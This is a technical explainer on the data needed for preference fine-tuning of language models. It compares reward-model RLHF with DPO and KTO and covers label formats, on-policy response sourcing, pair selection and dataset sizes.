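# Data requirements for preference fine-tuning: reward models, direct preference optimisation and unlabelled prompts

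## Preference pairs and the two pipelines that train on them

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons, in which someone judges which of two responses to the same request is better. It usually follows pretraining on web text, which gives the model its command of language, and supervised fine-tuning on responses that people wrote, which teaches it to follow instructions. The comparisons then refine what the model does. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a practical reason for this last step: people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert one.

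Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. In the reward-model pipeline, the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate network, the reward model, to give any response a single score in line with the comparisons. They then train the language model with reinforcement learning to produce responses that score well. In the direct pipeline, they train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Both pipelines start from the same labels, but they use different data overall.

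### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt (the text the model has to respond to), two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. *Dataset formats and types*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's training library TRL, gives a very short example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue." and the rejected response is "green."

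Real pairs are messier, as in a comparison Rafailov and colleagues print, which is based on a Reddit post from a weight-loss forum. The poster loves pasta, has found a high-fibre brand with a little over half the usual calories, and wonders what the catch is. In one model's summary, the poster is cutting back on calories, has found a pasta that looks like a good substitute, and asks whether it is too good to be true. In the other, the poster wants to lose weight without giving up pasta and asks whether there is a high-fibre kind to eat more of. GPT-4 served as an AI judge, a language model prompted to choose the better response in place of a person. It picked the first summary, and its stated reason was that this summary did not assume a need for weight loss. That reason is debatable, given the forum. A training record would leave out this reasoning and keep only the post, the two summaries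 and a single bit recording which summary won.

The label is also relative. As Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response is often just better than the alternative, not necessarily correct. A model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong.

A single ranking can supply many preference pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. These pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They got much better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.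 The number of prompts therefore matters as well as the number of pairs, since 36 pairs from one ranking presumably carry much less information than 36 pairs from 36 prompts.

### From labels to a reward model

Both pipelines usually rest on the same assumption about where labels come from. The Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general, supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

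$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the hidden scores of the two responses and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that the person picks the higher-scoring response, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

So the model expects people to disagree, and they do. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. As a rough conversion, if every pair had the same gap, two labellers would agree that often when each of them picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6. (Real datasets mix obvious pairs with near-ties, so nobody should read much into the exact figure.)

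Training a reward model means finding scores that make the collected labels as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues started from the supervised fine-tuned model, removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the standard loss is

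$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the network's score and the expectation is an average over the labelled pairs. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected response above the chosen one.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score, or any amount that depends only on the prompt, leaves the loss unchanged. The labels therefore determine how responses to the same prompt compare with each other, but they don't fix the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the responses their labellers had written averaged zero. DPO depends on the zero point being free in this way.

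### The objective that both pipelines share

The language model under training is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it responds to prompt $x$ with $y$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training. The goal is a policy that earns high reward without moving too far from the reference:

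$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

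Without that penalty, the policy could start producing text unlike anything in the labelled pairs, where the reward model's scores mean little, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which higher reward-model scores come with lower true quality.

The reward-model pipeline works towards this objective by trial and error. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and one step of the loop goes roughly like this:

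- Draw a prompt from a pool.
- Let the policy write a response to it.
- Score the response with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
- Adjust the policy so that responses with a high net score become more likely.

No person reads the new responses. The labels did their work earlier, when they trained the reward model.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt. The policy should maximise the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over its own responses. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

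$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it. The expression becomes the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore the rescaled distribution itself:

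$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The optimal policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Nobody can build the optimal policy this way, however, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write.

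The way round this is to read the equation backwards. Write $\ell^*(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the optimal policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The intractable part now stands alone, and it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and asking once more that the labels be as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

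$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_c) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the same log-ratio with $\pi_\theta$ in the numerator.

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in place of the network's score. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, another chapter of his textbook, Lambert remarks that DPO does fit a reward model, which people often miss, and that the policy also serves as that model.

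Rafailov and colleagues also prove that any reward function matches the implicit reward of some policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, provided the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. In theory, the substitution therefore loses nothing, and the two pipelines have the same optimum. But the proof allows the policy to be any distribution, and its guarantee does not extend to real networks trained on a finite set of labels. Experiments that run both pipelines on the same pairs do find differences.

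### One pair through both losses

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response at 1.2 and the rejected one at 0.7. The gap is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss is $-\ln 0.622$, or about 0.474.

DPO uses the log-probability of each whole response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and −38 under the policy, and the rejected response has −35 under the reference model and −38 under the policy. The log-ratios are +2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is again 0.5, and the loss is again 0.474. The rejected response was $e^5$ times as probable as the chosen one under the reference model, and training has made the two equally probable under the policy.

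When DPO training starts, the policy and reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. Each pair's update to the policy is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 at the start, 0.378 for the pair above, and 0.622 for a pair that the implicit reward ranks the wrong way round by the same margin. The weighting matters, because when Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones without it, the resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts trailed off into repetitions of the word "when".

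The value of $\beta$ affects how far a pair can move the policy before the loss flattens out. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.5, the same log-ratios of +2 and −3 would give a gap of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so the pair would move the policy little further.

Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also differ by 5 and give the same loss of 0.474, but here the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training. The probabilities of both responses can fall, with the rejected one falling further, which Lambert describes as a known weakness. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation likewise notes that the margin typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely. The lost probability may go to responses that appear in no pair.

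### Where data enters each pipeline

Both pipelines use labelled pairs in the same form, and a developer can give each the same number. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two this way in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, using one set of pairs to train both the policy in DPO and the reward model for PPO.

Basic DPO trains only on preference pairs. Its loss requires a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so it cannot be computed for an unlabelled prompt (one for which no one has judged any responses).

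Besides preference pairs, the reward-model pipeline needs prompts for its reinforcement-learning stage. The policy responds to these prompts and the reward model scores the responses, so the prompts need no labels. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on a separate set of about 31,000 prompts "without any human labels", all of them from users of OpenAI's interface. The two stages can also share prompts. Ivison and colleagues observe that most earlier work had used either the reward model's training prompts or a generic pool of requests that users might make.

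Hugging Face's trainers for DPO and reward models take preference pairs, while its trainers for GRPO and RLOO, two reinforcement-learning methods, take only prompts. A developer can turn a preference dataset into a prompt-only one by deleting the responses. The library has no tool for the reverse conversion, since someone would have to supply the responses and judge which is better.

The derivation defines the optimal policy separately for each prompt, so for an ideal learner the reward and the reference model would fully determine the policy, and extra prompts would change nothing. Real policies have to generalise from the prompts they train on, so extra prompts may help, but the derivation does not show by how much. Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO with DPO on summarisation, with PPO also training on unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use. They left open whether a DPO policy could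 benefit from such prompts by labelling its own responses.

During PPO, the policy generates responses to the prompts and trains on them. These responses are on-policy, meaning that the model in training or a recent version of it wrote them. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs whose responses a model or person wrote beforehand. Online variants of DPO generate new responses during training, and Hugging Face's trainer for one of them takes only prompts as data, but these methods then need another source of judgements.

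Both pipelines need a reference model, which normally requires no extra labels. Hugging Face's DPO trainer uses the policy as it was before training by default. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a substitute reference model on the chosen responses from the labelled pairs, then using the same pairs for DPO.

The AI company Thinking Machines presents the same choice to users in its documentation, which describes DPO as simpler and cheaper and the two-stage pipeline as more flexible. The table lists the inputs to each pipeline, with DPO in its basic form.

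| Input | Reward-model pipeline | Direct pipeline (DPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | Yes, to train the reward model | Yes, to train the policy |
| Unlabelled prompts | Yes, for the reinforcement-learning stage | No |
| Reference model | Yes, in the KL penalty | Yes, inside the loss |
| Fresh generations | Yes, written by the policy and scored by the reward model | No, the responses are fixed before training |

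## What to collect and which model should write the responses

Before collecting labelled pairs, a team has to decide what to ask the labellers and which model will write the responses they judge. The form of the label determines which training methods can use it, and the source of the responses affects how much a model can learn from each label.

### The form of the label

The simplest label is a choice between two responses. Many projects also ask annotators how much better the winner is. *Preference Data*, another chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes a five-point scale from a clear win for A, through a tie, to a clear win for B. Anthropic's early work on RLHF used an eight-point scale, which forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Anthropic reduced the answers to a winner and a loser before training its reward model.

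The standard losses of both pipelines don't use grades or ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their labellers to mark ties between responses of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs from training. The grade is still worth recording, because it shows which of a reward model's judgements developers can rely on. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, the reward models were much more accurate on pairs that labellers had graded "significantly better" than on those graded "negligibly better". Meta considers accuracy on the clearer pairs more important for the final model, which makes sense, since misjudging a near-tie does little harm.

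Labellers can also rate each response separately, for example from 1 to 5. Two responses to the same prompt with different ratings make a preference pair. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models, the highest-rated response to each prompt was paired with a random lower-rated one.

Ratings can cover several aspects of quality. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers gave every response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. Developers have to combine such ratings into one ordering before either standard loss can use them, but they can change the weights later. This could have helped Ouyang and colleagues, who told labellers to put helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A choice made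 under one set of priorities, recorded without ratings, is weak evidence of what the labeller would have chosen under the other.

Some pairs need no labeller. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. In another example, from Lambert, a developer asks a model twice for a short poem about a goldfish, once with an instruction to start each sentence with the letter g and once without. The training record keeps the prompt with the instruction. The poem written for that prompt becomes the chosen response, and the other poem becomes the rejected response.

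### Rankings and the pairs inside them

Ranking is a quick way to get many pairs from one prompt. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, but the pairs are not independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also rank above C. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, while four responses have only 24 possible orders. With nine responses, 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion ways, while there are only 362,880 possible orders. A ranking of nine therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry.

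Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so a reward model trained on shuffled pairs can be updated on it eight separate times in one pass over the data. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the overfitting they saw to this repetition.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same update, which also saved computation because the network scored each response only once. They divided the loss by the number of pairs, so that a prompt with nine responses counted no more than a prompt with four. Each batch held 64 prompts and therefore up to 2,304 pairs. They still trained for only one pass, since further passes quickly made the model overfit. DPO can use the same pairs, and grouping them should help for the same reason, but they tested grouping only on reward models.

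Labellers usually judge only the last turn of a conversation. If they judge every turn, the conversation normally continues from the response they chose, and developers can treat each turn as a separate training prompt. Those prompts share much of their text, so ten turns of one conversation are probably less useful for training than ten separate conversations.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

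Many products ask users to rate a single response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Neither the standard reward model loss nor the direct preference optimisation loss can use this label, because there is no second response to compare. A developer could still train a reward model as an ordinary classifier that predicts whether users will approve of a response.

In the direct pipeline, the main option is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed for labels of this kind. The name refers to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. In DPO, the rejected response provides the reference point for the chosen one. KTO uses the policy's overall drift from the reference model instead:

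$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

With $\ell_\theta(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy and the reference model, the loss for one response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell_\theta(y) - z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \ell_\theta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.} \end{cases}$$

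The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are both 1 by default. At the start of training the log-ratio and $z_0$ are zero, so every response has a loss of 0.5. Suppose later that $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0 = 1$. A good response with a log-ratio of +2 then has a loss of 0.475, and a bad response with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.401. If $z_0$ rises to 2 while the good response's log-ratio stays at +2, its loss returns to 0.5. Raising a good response's log-ratio therefore lowers its loss only if the log-ratio rises faster than $z_0$, which measures the policy's overall drift.

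Calculating $z_0$ exactly would require many new samples from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use a biased estimate that takes little compute. They pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and set the average to zero if it is negative.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests KTO on existing preference data by treating each chosen response as good and each rejected response as bad, which turns $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples. The paper calls this assumption naive, and the assumption does mislabel the worse of two excellent responses as bad. For ratings, the paper suggests setting a threshold between good and bad and giving extreme scores more weight.

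*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares DPO and KTO by training a derivative of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback for one pass with each method. The model solved 40.0% of the mathematical reasoning problems in GSM8K after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. When KTO used only one response from each pair, which halved the data, the model solved 50.0%. KTO had no such advantage on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where all three models scored between 58.0% and 58.6%.

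KTO can also handle a shortage of good examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good responses from Llama-7B's training data, and KTO still outperformed DPO. They generally recommend making the total weight on good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. With one good response for every ten bad ones, $\lambda_U$ can stay at 1 while $\lambda_D$ rises to between 10 and 15. Where avoiding bad outputs matters more, as in preventing toxicity, they suggest giving bad examples more total weight than good ones.

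All of these labels came from converted comparisons, so the experiments do not show how well KTO works on clicks from real users, who may rate only the responses that please or annoy them most. For projects that already have pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to work better when the labels are consistent and KTO when they are noisy or contradictory. KTO makes almost no update for a response whose log-ratio is very far from $z_0$. This protects the policy from some mislabelled examples, but it may also stop it learning from hard examples that are labelled correctly.

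| Form of label | For a reward model or DPO | For KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice | Use as it is | Chosen becomes good, rejected becomes bad |
| Graded choice | Drop the ties and keep only the winner | Convert as for a single choice |
| Ranking of $K$ responses | Split into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and keep them in one batch | Convert the pairs, though middle responses then count as both good and bad |
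| Ratings, overall or by aspect | Combine aspects, then pair a higher-rated response with a lower-rated one | Combine aspects, then set a threshold |
| Thumbs up or down | Make a pair if one prompt has a response of each kind | Use as it is |

### Why the source of the responses matters

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose an unrelated model wrote the rejected response, and the policy gives it a log-probability of −300. Training might lower this to −310 and leave the chosen response's probability unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, but the policy's behaviour may hardly change, because it would almost never have written that response or anything much like it. The policy's own typical mistakes appear in no pair, so their probabilities change only as a side effect.

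The same update is more useful if the policy wrote the rejected response. Any particular long response is improbable, but the update also affects similar responses, which the policy does produce in this case.

A reward model can score whatever the policy writes, so the reward-model pipeline avoids this problem at first, but it runs into a related one as the policy moves away from the responses in the labelled pairs. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that reward models are less accurate on examples that differ from their training data. They were overconfident on responses slightly outside that data but well calibrated on responses far outside it. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy that changes gradually will reach the slightly unfamiliar responses first.

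Both arguments favour on-policy responses. Lambert notes that, for preference data, people use "on-policy" loosely to mean responses from the current family of models rather than from the exact version in training. Ouyang and colleagues' data is on-policy in this looser sense, because most of their comparisons used responses from their supervised fine-tuned models and some from their PPO policies. Lambert cites *RewardBench 2* (2025) to support using on-policy data rather than popular datasets that pool responses from many models, but he also says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented.

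### Experiments with on-policy and off-policy responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how much it matters when the policy writes its own responses. They used four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. A preference model with 11 billion parameters took the place of human judges and relabelled every pair. (A preference model compares two responses directly, whereas a reward model scores one at a time.)

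Some policies then trained offline on these fixed pairs. Others trained online, with the policy writing two new responses to a prompt and a smaller preference model choosing the better one. That smaller model had learned from the same fixed pairs, so the online policies got no additional information from the large judge. All the policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, a close relative of DPO called IPO.

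The online policies generally did better at a given KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues also trained policies of up to 11 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed only slowly as the policies grew.

One of their measurements supports the argument about DPO's loss. The offline policies learned to identify the preferred response in the fixed pairs 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the pairs correlated only weakly with win rate. A policy can evidently become better at ranking other models' responses without becoming much better at writing its own.

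To find the reason, Tang and colleagues saved everything that an online policy wrote during training, shuffled it, and trained a new policy on it offline. This helped little except on the Chatbot Arena data, even though the new policy saw the same responses and labels. The difference was timing, because shuffling meant that the new policy was trained early on with responses that a much later version of the online policy had written. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses do not have to come from the latest version of the policy.

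Better responses did not close the gap either. Pairs written entirely by the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, improved the starting model only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. This is probably the paper's most useful result for someone planning a dataset, who might naturally assume that the strongest available model should write the responses.

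Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found a case in which on-policy responses hardly matter. They built tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length. In one, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the reference model already tended to produce.

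They trained policies with PPO and varied how many responses the policy wrote before training on them. With larger batches, more of the responses were out of date by the time the policy used them. Fresher responses gave better results when the goal was brevity and made little difference when the goal was average length. They also tested an on-policy version of DPO, in which the policy wrote several responses and a reward model's scores determined which was chosen and which was rejected. This version beat ordinary DPO on the brevity task and roughly matched it on the average-length task.

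Off-policy pairs may be good enough when the model already behaves roughly as desired. If the model seldom shows the desired behaviour, there is more reason to use responses it generates itself. Sampling a few dozen of its responses before collecting any labels should give a fair idea of which situation applies.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained three chat models, two Llama and one Gemma, with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, varying only which models wrote the responses. For pairs from a single model, they sampled five responses to each prompt and used the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. For mixed pairs, they took one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B and used the reward model to rank them. The table shows the two Llama models' length-controlled win rates against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, with GPT-4o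 mini as the judge.

| Who wrote the responses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 14.1% | 20.0% |

Llama 2's own responses raised its win rate by 9.8 percentage points, while Gemma's raised it by only 3.3. The result for Llama 3.2 is less clear. Gemma's responses did slightly better on AlpacaEval, but the model's own responses led by 18.9% to 15.9% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark. The mixed pairs were also at a disadvantage because they did not come from the best and worst of five samples, so mixing may not fully explain their lower scores for Llama 2. The worst results came from pairs in which Gemma's response always counted as the chosen one, without any comparison. Those pairs left Llama 3.2 at 10.3%, below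 its starting score.

These experiments used small models, and automatic judges in place of people. On-policy responses are still a sensible default because the experiments agree, and anyone training a much larger model could run a small trial to check whether the advantage holds.

### How different the two responses should be

A wide gap in quality between the two responses makes a label more reliable, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. Tajwar and colleagues' results suggest that it might also help DPO increase the probability of the chosen response. On UltraFeedback, where a response from GPT-4 may be paired with one from GPT-3.5, DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On a dataset whose pairs came from a single model, both became less likely. However, the first experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters and the second one with 1.4 billion,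 and Tajwar and colleagues think model size also contributed to the difference.

A quality gap between paired responses is not enough if the responses are too far from what the policy writes. Tang and colleagues paired responses from an early stage of online training with responses from the end. These pairs had a large difference in quality but worked no better than pairs taken entirely from the end. Pairing the early responses with those of the starting model worked better.

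The two responses may also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. In Huang and Goyal's data, for example, Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, and a model trained on pairs that always favoured Gemma picked up the habit. To measure how much of the difference between two responses is useful, they propose the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_c - r_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

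Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The edit distance $e$ is the number of tokens you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p$ is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same reward margin and a $p$ of 20, but the responses are 100 edits apart in the first pair and 500 in the second, the first pair scores about 4.3 times as high.

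Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distances. The relationship with DCRM is moderate and flattened out at high values, which Huang and Goyal suspect reflects the limits of the reward model.

They also used DCRM to choose pairs. From several responses to the same prompt, they picked the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest reward margin. For Llama 2's own responses, this reduced the average edit distance from 427 to 370 but lowered the average reward margin only from 0.028 to 0.025. They report better results from the new pairs across their settings.

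A project that pays people for labels can apply part of this idea before anyone judges a pair, because both distances depend only on the texts and the reference model. A developer can calculate them and drop pairs whose responses differ greatly in length or style.

### Reusing old pairs

A label records that someone preferred one text to another, which remains true when a new model arrives. The risk with old pairs is that the new model's responses may be unlike either text.

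In the reward-model pipeline, old pairs remain useful as long as they resemble the new policy's responses, and a team can add fresh pairs to the old ones. Ouyang and colleagues describe a cycle in which labellers compare responses from the current best policy, and their comparisons are used to train a new reward model, which is then used to train the next policy. According to Lambert, Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

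The clearest sign of stale data is that the reward model is less accurate on new responses than on old ones. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model's accuracy fell within single training runs as the online policy drifted away from the original pairs. A team can check for this by having people label a small sample of the current policy's responses, then comparing the reward model's accuracy on that sample with its accuracy on held-out older pairs. Another sign is that the reward model's scores keep rising even though people have stopped preferring the new responses.

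Reusing old preference data is riskier with DPO, which has no separate model to judge the new policy's own responses. One remedy is to fine-tune the new model on the old responses before preference training. Tang and colleagues did this with all the responses in their dataset, both preferred and rejected. This made the fixed pairs approximately on-policy, and they found it hard to get better results with their other offline datasets. However, this fine-tuning may teach a strong new model to write like a weaker old one.

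Log-probabilities may also help predict which pairs will transfer. Huang and Goyal used the model they were about to train to measure the average difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. For Llama 2, this difference was 32 for its own pairs and 92 for Gemma's, and Gemma's pairs helped much less. For Llama 3.2, it was 120 for its own pairs and 85 for Gemma's, and Gemma's pairs worked about as well as its own. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the calculation needs no new labels, so it is an easy first test of an old dataset.

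When DPO trains on stale pairs, the loss may fall and the policy may get better at ranking the pairs while the responses it writes hardly improve. Detecting this requires comparing newly written responses. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is weaker evidence of the problem, since Tang and colleagues also observed it in their successful online runs.

How often a team needs fresh responses also depends on the algorithm. In Tajwar and colleagues' brevity task, PPO could make eight updates on each response without clearly performing worse, because it ignores responses that have become too unlikely or too likely under the current policy. A simpler method that trains only on the highest-scoring responses improved with a second update but got worse with many more. These results cover reuse within one training run, and neither they nor Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment show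 how many months a dataset will last.

Human labelling is slower. Lambert describes weekly batches delivered over about six weeks. The policy may change several times in that period, so it makes sense to have the newest acceptable version write the responses for each batch. When a pair becomes too old, the new model can respond to the same prompt again, and the team pays only for a new judgement.

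## How many labelled pairs to collect

The number of pairs needed varies by project. Published datasets range from a few thousand pairs to tens of millions, and the best current evidence suggests that each tenfold increase helps slightly less than the one before. A team that already has some pairs can estimate the benefit of collecting more by training on subsets of different sizes and measuring how quickly the results improve.

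### What projects have used

The table below lists ten projects. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are human-labelled datasets from Nvidia, and Tulu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes on an internet forum as labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million public pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced UltraMix, a selection of pairs from five public datasets, including Tulu 3's.

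| Project | Year | Size | Source of labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 33,000 prompts with rankings of 4 to 9 responses | People | Reward model, then PPO |
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 169,000 comparisons | People | Reward model, then PPO |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons | People | Reward models, then PPO |
| UltraFeedback | 2023 | About 64,000 prompts with four rated responses each | GPT-4 | Both pipelines |
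| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 7,000 comparisons | People | Reward model |
| Tulu 3 | 2024 | About 270,000 pairs | AI judge | DPO |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | About 40,000 comparisons | People | Reward model |
| UltraMix | 2025 | 190,000 pairs | Mixed, then filtered with a reward model | DPO |
| WorldPM | 2025 | About 15 million derived pairs | Forum votes | Reward model |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 2025 | 26 million pairs | People and AI judges | Reward model |

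The Tulu 3 figure is arithmetic, based on Djuhera and colleagues' remark that UltraMix is 30% smaller.

The rows count different things. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts yield about 200,000 pairs if each ranking has four responses and 1.2 million if each has nine. Wang and colleagues took two pairs per prompt from UltraFeedback, so that no response appeared twice, and got about 100,000 pairs. Taking one pair per prompt from the same ratings would give about 60,000, and taking all six possible pairs would give more than 300,000.

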